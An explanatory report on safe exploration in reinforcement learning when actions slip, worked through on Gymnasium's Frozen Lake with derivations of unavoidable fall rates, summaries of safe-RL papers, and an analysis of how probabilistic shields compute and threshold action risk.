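# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when actions can slip

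## What does it mean to explore safely when actions can slip?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Nobody shows the agent the right answer, so it has to try actions to find out which ones lead to high rewards. Some of them turn out badly, and on a real machine a bad action can cause damage. Safe exploration means keeping such events rare or absent while the agent is still learning. This is harder when actions can slip, meaning that they do not always have the intended effect. For example, a vehicle can end up in a ditch after a sensible steering choice because a wheel skidded.

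### States, actions and Q-learning

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test worlds from DeepMind, describes an MDP as having states, actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

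Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the method to know first. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and it is zero if s′ ends the episode. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate from this step and the previous table entry. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference to add to the entry. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but they still affect the entry because common outcomes update it more often than rare ones.

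An agent that always took the action with the highest entry in its table would stick with the first one that worked. The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry.

### The frozen lake

Frozen Lake is a toy problem that fits the whole difficulty onto sixteen squares. It comes with Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments for reinforcement learning, and its standard small map looks like this:

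```
SFFF
FHFH
FFFH
HFFG
```

S is the start, G the goal, F frozen ice and H a hole. The holes are the unsafe states, and each fall counts as one unsafe event. The agent can choose left, down, right or up. According to Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* documentation, it then moves in the chosen direction or in either of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. A slip is a transition to somewhere other than where the action was meant to take the agent, so two in three moves on this ice are slips. A move off the edge of the map leaves the agent where it is. An episode ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 steps. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including a fall.

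The square just below the start shows what this does to ordinary judgement. It has a hole to its right.

| Chosen action | Where the agent lands, 1/3 each | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|
| Left | same square, start, square below | 0 |
| Up | start, same square, hole | 1/3 |
| Down | square below, same square, hole | 1/3 |
| Right | hole, start, square below | 1/3 |

An agent on its way down should push left, against the edge, and wait for the ice to carry it down.

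Users can now adjust how slippery Frozen Lake is. A success rate of 3/4, for instance, leaves a 1/8 chance of slipping in each sideways direction. A separate setting changes the rewards. The library added both options in version 1.2.1, released on 23 September 2025 (Gymnasium, 2026). Before that, it offered only a success rate of 1/3 or no slipping at all, and researchers who wanted less slipping had to write their own version. Papers that report results on "Frozen Lake" may therefore have used quite different slip probabilities.

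### Chance and ignorance

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) distinguishes inherent uncertainty from parameter uncertainty, and the lake has both. Inherent uncertainty is chance. Someone who knows the exact probabilities from the documentation still falls one time in three after choosing "down" beside that hole. Parameter uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities, and data can reduce it.

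Suppose an agent tries "down" on that square n times and estimates the chance of falling from the results. The typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p = 1/3 is the true chance of falling. The error is about 0.09 after 30 tries and about 0.009 after 3,000, but the chance of falling on each try is still 1/3. Small samples can also mislead the agent. Five tries in a row go well with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, so roughly one agent in eight would see no falls after trying a dangerous action five times.

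Collecting the data is dangerous, since trying "down" thirty times leads to ten falls on average. An agent that knew the ice was equally slippery everywhere could measure the slips in the top left corner, where no single move can end in a hole, and apply the result elsewhere, but a plain Q-learning table has no place for that prior knowledge. Gymnasium also returns the transition probability with every step, so the agent stays ignorant of it only if the experimenter makes the learner disregard it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this ignorance as the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities. In its experiments, that distance changed most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes, so the agent went through those episodes with a poor estimate.

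### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". These are separate requirements, because an agent can fall many times during training and still learn a policy that is as safe as the map allows.

Exploration alone can make an agent fall into a hole even after it has learned the safe action. On the square beside the hole, an agent whose value table is already correct prefers "left", which cannot lead into the hole. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it still picks one of the other three with probability 0.075, and each of those leads into the hole one time in three. The agent therefore falls on 2.5% of its visits to that square, compared with none if exploration is switched off.

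Q-learning also doesn't account for this danger, because the maximum in its update assumes that the best action follows, even when exploration will sometimes choose another. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its value estimates include the damage from its own random moves. Leike and colleagues built a test in which drinking whisky raises an agent's exploration rate to 0.9. Their Q-learning agent drank the whisky and then acted mostly at random, while their Sarsa agent learned to walk around the flask.

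The term "safe exploration" predates most of the methods it now covers. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) sought to "define and address" the problem for industrial plants, and tested their method on a simulated gas turbine. They pointed out that random and ε-greedy exploration cannot be safe, and they required that a safe policy exist and that exploration start from a safe state. Actions in the simulation did not slip, and the paper listed the analysis of the method on stochastic systems as an open question. The 2015 survey divided the scattered work into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. It also claimed that without some outside knowledge, an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid undesirable situations completely.

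A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues brought the problem into the AI safety literature with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote that engineers often get by with hard-coded rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know what they are, but for an agent running a power grid, the list may be too long to write. They asked for a suite of toy environments with pitfalls that a clever agent could foresee, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* supplied such a suite in 2017.

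The safe exploration task in "AI Safety Gridworlds" puts a robot on an island. The robot must reach a goal without touching the water, "even during learning", and it receives its distance to the nearest water as extra information. Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to solve the task, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times along the way because neither had a mechanism for using the distance signal. Moves on the island always succeed, so these failures came from learning by trial and error rather than from slips.

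Researchers still use the island gridworld, for instance in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025). The term "safe exploration" is now also used outside gridworlds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applies it to any harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process, with self-driving cars on public roads as the example. In a gridworld, by contrast, the designer has declared in advance which squares count as harm.

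### Why a penalty for falling does not settle it

By default, an agent that falls on Frozen Lake loses only its chance of reaching the goal in that episode. Adding a large negative reward for falling, the obvious fix, helps shape the finished policy but does much less to prevent falls during training.

The small map has eleven squares on which the agent can act, which gives 44 pairs of square and action, and 25 of these can lead straight into a hole. Q-learning updates the table one entry at a time, so the penalty enters each of those 25 entries only after the agent has chosen that action on that square and fallen. Nothing in the method prevents this first fall, though with a penalty of 100 and α = 0.1 it moves the entry from 0 to −10, which may well be enough to prevent a second.

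An agent can also fail repeatedly while correctly maximising its average return. Suppose two routes lead to a goal worth 1. The careful route never fails, but it is slow, so discounting reduces its value to 0.9. The quick route returns the full 1 if it succeeds and −c if it fails, which happens with probability p. Its average value is (1 − p) − pc, which exceeds 0.9 whenever p is below 0.1/(1 + c). With c = 10, that limit is about 0.009. An agent that maximises expected return will therefore take a quick route that fails once in 200 trips, and over 10,000 episodes it will fail about 50 times.

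One could drop the average and judge each action by its worst outcome. García and Fernández describe a variant of Q-learning by Matthias Heger, from 1994, that does this by never letting an entry rise:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

This idea works worst when actions can slip, because almost any action then has some terrible possible outcome, and the rule ignores how unlikely it is. When Chris Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a cliff task with random outcomes, the agent became so pessimistic that using the rule could do more harm than good.

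Using a bigger penalty seems simpler, and it has some theoretical support. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that in a deterministic environment there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal controller both safe and best at its task, and that raising the penalty further does no harm. Their proof concerns the controller at the end of learning, and they state that they do not address safety during learning.

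With slips, the size of the penalty starts to depend on the ice. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks that end at a goal or in an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it makes the unsafe ending as unlikely as possible, which may be well above zero. They derive a threshold for the reward in unsafe states, below which every optimal policy is safe in that sense:

R̄ = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C }

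R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that is certain to finish. C measures how much control the agent has. For each pair of policies, find the state where switching between them most changes the chance of ending safely. C is the smallest of these changes across all pairs, and it shrinks towards zero as outcomes depend more on chance. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, D = 20 and C = 0.5, the threshold is −44, and halving C doubles it to −88.

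An agent that does not know the slip probabilities cannot compute C or D, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it estimate the penalty from its own value estimates. When actions slip, the estimated penalty grows as the agent keeps entering the unsafe state by accident. They tested this with Q-learning on a small grid with lava, where, with a set probability, a random action replaced the agent's choice. At a slip probability of 0.25, fixed penalties near zero produced unsafe policies, and penalties closer to −5 slowed learning. When they raised the slip probability from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty but still failed more often, because it started next to the lava.

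Penalties can also make an agent too cautious. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Frozen Lake with mild ice, where moves succeed with probability 0.95 and a fall carries a penalty of 1. An agent trained with a standard algorithm stayed in the safe area near the start and never learned to cross. The agent did succeed with a shield, a component outside the learner that blocks actions when their estimated risk is too high. These results were averages of five runs at default settings, so the unshielded agent might have learned to cross with better tuning. But *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern on the island, where the failure penalty discouraged exploration and the agent settled on a sub-optimal policy.

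On the standard lake, an agent that always chooses "up" can only slide left and right along the top row, which has no holes. It never falls, but it never reaches the goal either. A low number of falls therefore means little unless we also know whether the agent reached the goal and how few falls are possible for an agent that does.

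## How low can the number of unsafe events go?

Chance and ignorance both limit how few unsafe events are possible. On Frozen Lake, simple algebra gives the limit due to chance exactly.

### What chance alone costs on Frozen Lake

Number the squares by rows:

```
 0 S    1 F    2 F    3 F
 4 F    5 H    6 F    7 H
 8 F    9 F   10 F   11 H
12 H   13 F   14 F   15 G
```

Suppose for now that an episode has no time limit. The policy most likely to reach the goal is then:

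| Square | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Left | Up | Left | Left | Up | Down | Left | Right | Down |

Let p₀ be the chance of reaching the goal from square 0 under this policy, p₁ the chance from square 1, and so on. Each chance is the average over the three equally likely landing squares, with 1 for the goal and 0 for a hole:

```
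p0  = (p0 + p0 + p4) / 3          p8  = (p4 + p8 + p9) / 3
p1  = (p1 + p0 + p2) / 3          p9  = (p13 + p8 + p10) / 3
p2  = (p2 + p1 + p3) / 3          p10 = (p9 + p6 + p14) / 3
p3  = (p3 + p3 + p2) / 3          p13 = (p14 + p9 + p13) / 3
p4  = (p4 + p0 + p8) / 3          p14 = (p14 + p13 + 1) / 3
p6  = (0 + p2 + p10) / 3
```

The first equation simplifies to p₀ = p₄. Simplifying the others the same way shows that squares 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9 share a single value, p. The equations for squares 13 and 14 then give p₁₃ = (1 + 2p)/3 and p₁₄ = (2 + p)/3. The equation for square 9 gives p₁₀ = (4p − 1)/3, and the one for square 6 gives p₆ = (7p − 1)/9. Substituting these into the equation for square 10 gives 36p − 9 = 19p + 5, so p = 14/17.

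Under this policy every episode eventually ends at the goal or in a hole, so the agent falls in the remaining 3/17 of episodes, about 17.6%. Switching to another action on any square never gives a higher average than the values above, so no policy can do better. Even an agent that follows this policy from the start will fall about 176 times in 1,000 episodes.

All of these falls happen on square 6, which lies between two holes. The agent never aims for that square, but reaches it by slipping right from 9 to 10 and then up from 10. On square 6, Up and Down each carry a 2/3 chance of falling, while Left and Right each carry a 1/3 chance. The best policy there is therefore to aim at a hole, which the agent avoids only if it slips. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) points out that randomness can create states like this, where every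 action is risky, and that there may be no policy that never enters an unsafe state.

The agent falls much less often when the ice is less slippery. If moves succeed with probability 3/4 and slip to each side with probability 1/8, the best policy is the same except that the agent chooses Up on square 6. With this policy, it falls in 2/297 of episodes, or about 0.7%.

### The price of never falling

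An agent that always chooses Up never falls but never reaches the goal, so the lowest possible number of falls depends on what else the agent has to achieve. We define the unavoidable risk as the lowest chance of an unsafe event that any policy can achieve while still doing the task as well as required. On the standard ice, this risk is 3/17 if the agent must reach the goal as often as possible and zero if it doesn't have to reach the goal.

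An agent could also compromise by flipping a coin before each episode to choose between these two policies. It would then reach the goal in 7/17 of episodes and fall in 3/34, which halves both the successes and the falls. Without a time limit, no policy can beat this ratio of three falls to fourteen successes. The agent can stay forever without risk only in the top row, so it either stays there or keeps moving until it reaches the goal or a hole. Waiting there reduces the number of attempts without making any attempt safer.

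*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) defines a related quantity, the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state under any policy. If this probability exceeds the designer's limit at the start, the problem has no solution. On Frozen Lake, this probability is zero at the start because the agent can stay in the top row, so any limit can be met. But with a limit of 5%, the agent could reach the goal in at most 23% of episodes.

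The usual limit of 100 steps changes these numbers. On the standard ice, the policy in the table reaches the goal in about 74% of episodes, falls in about 16%, and runs out of time in the other 10%. It falls less often than without the limit only because some episodes end before the agent would have fallen.

A time limit can also favor risky choices. An agent on square 2 with five steps left can reach the goal only through square 6, since the safer route takes at least eight steps. On the less slippery ice, the careful policy takes 128 steps on average just to get from the start to square 9, because the agent spends most of its time pushing against the edge until it slips. Many episodes would end before it got there, so reaching the goal in time often means accepting more than the 0.7% risk.

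### Why nothing rules out the first fall

Suppose exactly one of the four actions on some square leads into a hole, and the agent doesn't know which. There are then four possible versions of the world, each with a different fatal action. The agent's experience so far is the same in all four, so its probability of choosing any given action is too. Those four probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one version the agent falls on its next move with probability 1/4 or more. A better learning algorithm can't change this. Experience from other squares helps only if the agent already knows that it carries over.

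In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues accept that a learner without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training, so they try to bound how often it takes unsafe actions. Their simplest case is a row of slot machines, some of which damage the player with an unknown probability. The player drops a machine the first time it does damage, so each machine does damage at most once. A machine that does damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ pulls on average, so the expected number of pulls on unsafe machines is at most the sum of 1/μ over those machines. A machine that does damage once in 1,000 pulls therefore takes a long time to find.

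They extend this to MDPs with a table that marks pairs of state and action as unsafe. The algorithm marks a pair if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state where every action already has a mark. The expected number of samples T before it has found all the unsafe pairs satisfies

E[T] ≤ (L + 1) · (|S||A| / ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. The lag, L, is the longest delay before damage from an unsafe choice can appear. The same expression bounds the expected number of times the learner tries an unsafe state-action pair. The proof assumes that the learner can sample any pair at any time, which is easy in a simulator but not for a robot that has to travel to each state.

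The method works badly when actions slip, because it treats a pair as unsafe if any chance of damage remains, however well the agent acts afterwards. On Frozen Lake, that rules out 40 of the 44 pairs and leaves only Up on the four squares of the top row, so the agent would learn never to fall but would also never reach the goal. Castellano and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that allows a fixed number of unsafe events per run. This doesn't help on the lake either, because one fall ends the episode, so allowing one fall rules out nothing.

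Their simulation of a robot steering around an obstacle shows the benefit of finding the dangers first, though the robot found them by hitting the obstacle and walls. It spent two million episodes learning which state-action pairs to avoid, choosing randomly among the actions it still presumed safe. It then learned to reach a goal, and succeeded in all 100 test runs at each stage they tested. A standard Q-learning agent succeeded in 49 of 100 test runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes.

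### Knowing the map, or trusting the neighbourhood

If the agent knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety, it can calculate risks before it moves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield, which uses these probabilities to restrict the agent's actions, keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a chosen limit throughout training. The agent doesn't have to enter unsafe states to learn which actions are risky, but it can still reach one by chance, with probability up to that limit.

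An agent also needs less knowledge if similar states are similarly safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, say that safe exploration is impossible without any prior knowledge of what is safe. They assume that each state has an unknown safety value, which must not fall below a threshold h, and that this value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the agent is confident that the value at one state is at least l, then the value at distance d is at least l − L·d. If l − L·d is at least h, the agent knows that the new state is safe before going there.

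The SafeMDP algorithm estimates each state's safety value with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The agent visits only states that it can classify as safe, reach by a safe path, and safely return from. A theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

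The theorem requires a set of safe starting states with safe paths between them, bounded measurement noise and smooth safety values. It also requires known, deterministic transitions, so the guarantee doesn't cover slips. Frozen Lake's safety values also aren't smooth enough for the theorem to be useful. Suppose ice has a value of 1, holes have a value of 0 and the threshold is 1/2. A hole can be next to ice, so L must be at least 1 per square. From a safe square, the agent can then conclude only that each neighbour's value is at least 1 − 1 = 0, so it can't rule out a hole.

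Steep ground is usually easier to detect in advance than a hole in the ice. Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could fail on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe action. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. The tests used less cautious settings than the theorem requires, so the results support the approach but aren't covered by its safety guarantee.

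### Keeping a way back

Many exploration methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, and so can always recover from a mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored much. They define an agent as safe if it can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98, when someone recalls it at a random moment. They don't require certainty, because an unlucky sequence of events could nearly always break the system.

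In Frozen Lake, slips can quickly reduce the agent's chance of returning to the start. The agent can return with certainty from anywhere in the top row. From square 4, just below the start, the best return policy succeeds with probability 19/21, or about 90%, and from square 9 with probability 5/7.

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities needs a way back that it can find. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely worlds, where the way home goes through a different state in each. A way home exists in both worlds, but the agent doesn't know which one to take, so setting out is unsafe. They therefore require a single return policy that works well enough on average over all the worlds the agent considers possible. Planning with the averaged transition probabilities isn't enough, because a policy can look safe in the average world but be unsafe in the worlds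 that were averaged.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists in this sense is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It keeps the guarantee but may rule out some safe exploration. The agent's beliefs about different places usually have to be linked too, so that it can learn about an action before trying it. In Moldovan and Abbeel's terrain examples, the agent learns about every move into and out of a square by seeing its height.

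Simulated rovers explored a larger area of Mars, 2 by 1 kilometres, for 15,000 steps. A rover without the safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. The rover that had to keep a 0.98 chance of return learned more than twice as much about the terrain, measured by how much its uncertainty about the heights fell, and a rover with a required chance of only 0.70 learned about eleven times as much. Caution can therefore improve exploration when mistakes are permanent, but too much caution still limits what the agent learns. Whether a move succeeded depended only on the terrain, so this experiment tested the danger of not knowing the terrain rather than the danger of slipping.

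### Starting from a safe policy

Designers sometimes have a policy that is safe but not very good, such as an old controller. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how an agent can build on such a policy. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost per episode must stay within a limit τ. The agent doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities, and the transitions may be random, so the result covers slips.

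The agent starts with a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below the limit τ, and runs it while collecting data. It pads each cost estimate with a safety margin that shrinks as the data accumulate. Once the starting policy's padded cost is comfortably below the limit, the agent considers every policy whose padded cost is within the limit and runs the one with the most promising reward. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the limit and the agent's total loss of reward over K episodes grows roughly as √K, so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

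If the agent knows that a policy with cost c⁰ exists but doesn't know the policy itself, a second algorithm keeps the total excess over the limit below a constant, however many episodes follow. In this total, episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it.

If each fall on Frozen Lake has a cost of 1 and τ = 0.2, the agent could start with even the useless policy of always choosing Up, because that policy has a cost of 0. It could later try policies that rarely leave the top row.

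But the agent could fall 200 times on average over 1,000 episodes and still have "zero violation" of the limit. The safety margins are also so wide that, with 16 squares and 100 steps per episode, the agent would have to run the always-Up policy for more than a trillion episodes before it could try anything else. The theorem shows that safe improvement is possible in principle, but this algorithm would be impractical even on a grid this small.

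### Asking for help

An agent that has to find the best policy in any possible world can't stop exploring, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this is fatal. The paper considers agents that can't start over after a disaster. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position with probability 1. This requirement is weak, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could there.

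The proof also assumes that the true environment offers no way of getting nearly maximal reward forever. If the agent gives up on some course of action, its experience so far is also consistent with a world where one more try would lead to maximal reward forever. An agent that must be optimal in every computable world can't ignore that possibility, so it keeps trying everything, infinitely often. If one of those things destroys it with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With ε = 0.01, that chance is below 1% after 500 tries. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which the paper calls being incapacitated.

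Frozen Lake avoids this result because each episode starts afresh. For an agent that can't start over, Cohen and colleagues propose giving up the search for the best policy and leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, lets the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn a lot from the outcome, and otherwise follows its own best estimate. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. This assumes the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers possible. The guarantee concerns reward, so safety still depends on having a mentor who doesn't cause disasters.

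The mentor acts, rather than vetoing the agent's ideas, because a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions by never thinking of it, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. A simpler rule for finite MDPs, from earlier work by Kosoy, lets the agent take an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. Under this rule, the agent's total loss of reward stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

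Asking for help has limits too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to maximise its chance of getting through every round without an irreparable mistake. That chance is the product of the chances for each round, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

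They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Their algorithm then asks less and less often, and its shortfall against the mentor goes to zero. But when actions can slip, even the best mentor may not avoid every unsafe event. On the standard Frozen Lake without a time limit, a mentor who reaches the goal as often as possible still falls in 3/17 of episodes, and so will an agent that learns to match it.

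## How does a shield work when the slip probabilities are known?

Shields, which block or replace actions that are too risky, were first used to safeguard reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer states the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent never enters a hole", and an algorithm builds the shield from this rule and an abstract model of the environment. The shield works with any learner because it doesn't depend on how the learner picks its actions. In their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. They wrote that the main drawback is the need for at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

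Their shield is designed for absolute safety, so it blocks any action that could lead to an avoidable violation later, however unlikely. On the standard Frozen Lake, it would keep the agent in the top row, choosing Up forever. Jansen and colleagues therefore designed a shield that allows some risk, and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. Over 300 training episodes in a small maze with one ghost, a Q-learning agent won 4% of its games without the shield and 84% with it. In a large maze with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, which checked only ten steps ahead. That wasn't enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

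### From a model to the risk of an action

The designer first needs a safety model, which is an MDP that keeps only what matters for safety and can leave out rewards. In Pac-Man, the safety model includes the ghosts' positions but not the uneaten dots, and leaving out the dots cut one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². For Frozen Lake, the safety model is the map plus the slip probabilities. Researchers call a shield computed from the true probabilities an oracle shield and compare other shields against it.

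The next step is to find β(s), the smallest chance of ever entering an unsafe state from s under any policy. It is 1 in a hole and 0 at the goal. Everywhere else it satisfies

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all next states. If several solutions exist, the smallest is the right one.

A computer can solve this by value iteration. It starts with β = 1 in the holes and β = 0 everywhere else, then applies the right-hand side to every square again and again. After n rounds, the value on each square is the lowest chance of falling within n steps. On the standard lake, the first round changes only square 6, which rises to 1/3, because every other square has an action that can't lead straight into a hole. The second round raises square 10 to 1/9, because its safest action leads to square 6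 one time in three. The values eventually settle here:

| Square | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0 | 1/28 | 11/28 | 1/14 | 3/28 | 5/28 | 1/14 | 1/28 |
| As a percentage | 0 | 3.6 | 39.3 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Safest action | Up | Left | Left or Right | Up | Down | Left | Right | Down |

The risk of an action is then the average of β over the places where the agent might land:

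risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′)

At the start, Left, Down and Right each lead to square 4 one time in three and otherwise keep the agent in the top row, so each has a risk of 1/3 × 1/28 = 1/84, or about 1.2%. Up has no risk. On square 2, every action except Up leads to square 6 one time in three, so each has a risk of 11/84, or about 13%. On squares 1 and 3, Left, Down and Right each have a 1/3 chance of leading straight into a hole.

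Value iteration approaches β from below, so stopping it early makes the ice look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this with interval iteration, a variant that also computes an upper bound, and build their shield from that bound.

Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead also underestimates the risk. On Frozen Lake, an agent that leaves the start and then acts as safely as possible needs at least six moves to fall, going through squares 4, 8, 9, 10 and 6, so a shield that looked only five steps ahead would calculate the risk of leaving as zero. Jansen and colleagues limited the number of steps partly to save computing time and partly because errors in a learned model accumulate over long horizons. They add that if a task never ends, the chance of an eventual violation is often 1, which makes it useless for comparing actions.

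### The threshold and the fallback

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that computes these risks and connects the resulting shield to Gymnasium. The user sets a risk threshold δ, and the shield allows actions whose risk is at most δ. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only the least risky one. A designer could instead choose a fixed fallback, such as braking.

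*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts states by what such a shield does in them. The shield allows every action in a safe state and blocks some, but not all, in a critical state. In a dangerous state, every action exceeds the threshold, so the shield uses its fallback. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened. On the standard lake with δ = 0.05, only the start is safe. Squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 14 are critical, and squares 6, 8, 9, 10 and 13 are dangerous. The shield therefore uses its fallback on five of the eleven squares where the agent can act.

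The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. The learning algorithm must be able to handle a list that changes from state to state. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is too risky. This works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that the replacements can bias what the agent learns.

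This bias can arise in Q-learning. Suppose an agent on square 4 proposes Down, and the post-shield carries out Left instead. If the agent records the result under Down, the table entry for Down gradually takes on the value of Left. The agent then has no reason to prefer Left. If someone later removes the shield, the agent may well choose Down, which leads into the hole one time in three. Recording the result under Left avoids this, but the agent must know which action the shield carried out.

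### Why a low threshold can still allow many falls

The threshold limits the risk of a single action, which is very different from the risk of a whole episode. This is what happens on the standard lake without a time limit, if the shield falls back on the least risky action:

| Threshold δ | What the shield allows | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/84 | Only Up in the top row | The agent never falls and never reaches the goal |
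| From 1/84 to just under 1/14 | Any action at the start, only the safest elsewhere | An agent that keeps trying to leave the top row falls in 3/17 of episodes |
| 0.14 | Also any action on squares 2 and 14 | Some allowed policies fall in 70% of episodes |

With a threshold of δ = 0.05, the shield never blocks the policy most likely to reach the goal, although that policy has a 17.6% chance of falling, more than three times the threshold. The shield still never blocks it at δ = 0.012, but lowering δ slightly further stops the agent from ever reaching the goal.

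The reason is that the shield calculates each risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. It gets a risk of 1/84 for Left at the start by assuming that an agent that slips down to square 4 will act as safely as it can from there and, if it gets back to the top row, will stay there. But the actual agent goes back to the start and chooses Left again, and the shield allows it again because the calculated risk is still only 1/84.

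Under this policy, the agent chooses an action on the start square an average of 252/17 (about 14.8) times per episode. Each of these choices adds 1/84 to the chance of falling. All its other choices are the safest available, so they add nothing. The total added risk is exactly 252/17 × 1/84 = 3/17.

The gap can be much wider. At δ = 0.14, the shield also allows Down on square 2, because its risk is only 13%. An agent could then always choose Down there, Up on the rest of the top row, and the safest action everywhere else. It would fall in 33/47 of episodes, or about 70%, by the same kind of calculation as before.

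Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still violate the safety rule with high probability. They mention a stricter alternative that assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action instead of the safest. On Frozen Lake, this would block every action at any threshold below 2/3, because a bad enough policy is certain to fall into a hole whichever square it starts from.

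Their own shield doesn't use an absolute threshold at all. It compares each action with the safest one available and allows action a if

k · risk(s, a) ≤ β(s)

Jansen and colleagues call this factor δ, but this report uses k to avoid confusion with the absolute threshold. With k = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with k = 1/2 it allows actions with up to twice the lowest possible risk, and with k = 0 it blocks nothing. They chose a relative rule so that the agent still has an allowed action in states where every action is risky.

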